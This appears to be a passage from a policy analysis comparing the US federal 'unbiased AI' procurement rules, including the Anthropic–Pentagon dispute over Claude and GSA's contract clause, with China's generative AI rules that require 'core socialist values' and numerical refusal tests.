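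The clearest case of pressure on a developer came from a different dispute. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because the two disagreed over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and nearly a dozen quickly did, according to CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer considered it a threat to national security, Yam News reported in August.

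This happened without anyone having to show that Claude's answers were slanted, so the case is not evidence of how officials will apply the neutrality principles. It does support the civil liberties groups' fear that purchasing can become a political weapon, because the president attached an ideological label to a company over what was mainly a disagreement about military use. A defender of the order could reply that a written standard, with notice and time to correct faults, protects vendors better than a sudden presidential command. That is a good argument for the notice provisions but a weaker one for GSA's power to suspend a model at any time.

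A second lawsuit, brought by a group of states in June 2026, challenges the administration's related ban on DEI activities by federal contractors. The states' attorneys general argue that the ban forces contractors to work out for themselves which activities the government might punish (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit targets Trump administration’s anti-DEI federal contract policies*). Vendors make much the same complaint about the phrase "ideological dogmas" in the AI order, so a ruling for the states could help a challenge to that order. But courts may judge a rule about the product a company sells differently from a rule about how it treats its staff.

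So far, critics have gained more from GSA's change of wording than from any court. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles, according to Will's report. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left "less opportunity for political weaponization", though officials could still stretch it. GSA can't abandon the principles entirely while the order stands, and vendors must still supply documents about them on request. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

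### China's demand for a stated ideology

China's government also regulates what models say about politics, but it names the ideology it wants. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including prosperity, democracy, equality, patriotism and friendship, and an American company could endorse most of them. The prohibitions are more specific. Services may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity.

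Chinese developers also face numerical tests, which American vendors do not. Under technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that refused every political question would fail. These figures make compliance easier to check, but they measure agreement with the state's list, not fairness between views.

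The American order requires models to be free of ideology, and the president decides what counts as ideology. Trump takes a position by naming DEI as a dogma and naming none from the right, though he presents this as removing one. The Chinese rule is more transparent on this point, because a user in Shanghai can read in it which values a chatbot has to support. A federal employee may assume that a model that passed the American test has no slant.

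The two systems differ far more in their reach. China's rules apply to services for the general public, so a developer that rejects the official values can't lawfully offer its chatbot to Chinese users. An American developer that rejects Trump's principles can keep every private customer, publish its reasons and take the government to court. Companies and advocacy groups submitted more than 75 comments on GSA's June draft, and GSA then cut most of the language they disliked. The truth-seeking principle would also work against Chinese censorship, because a model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would fail an American agency's demand for truthful answers about history.
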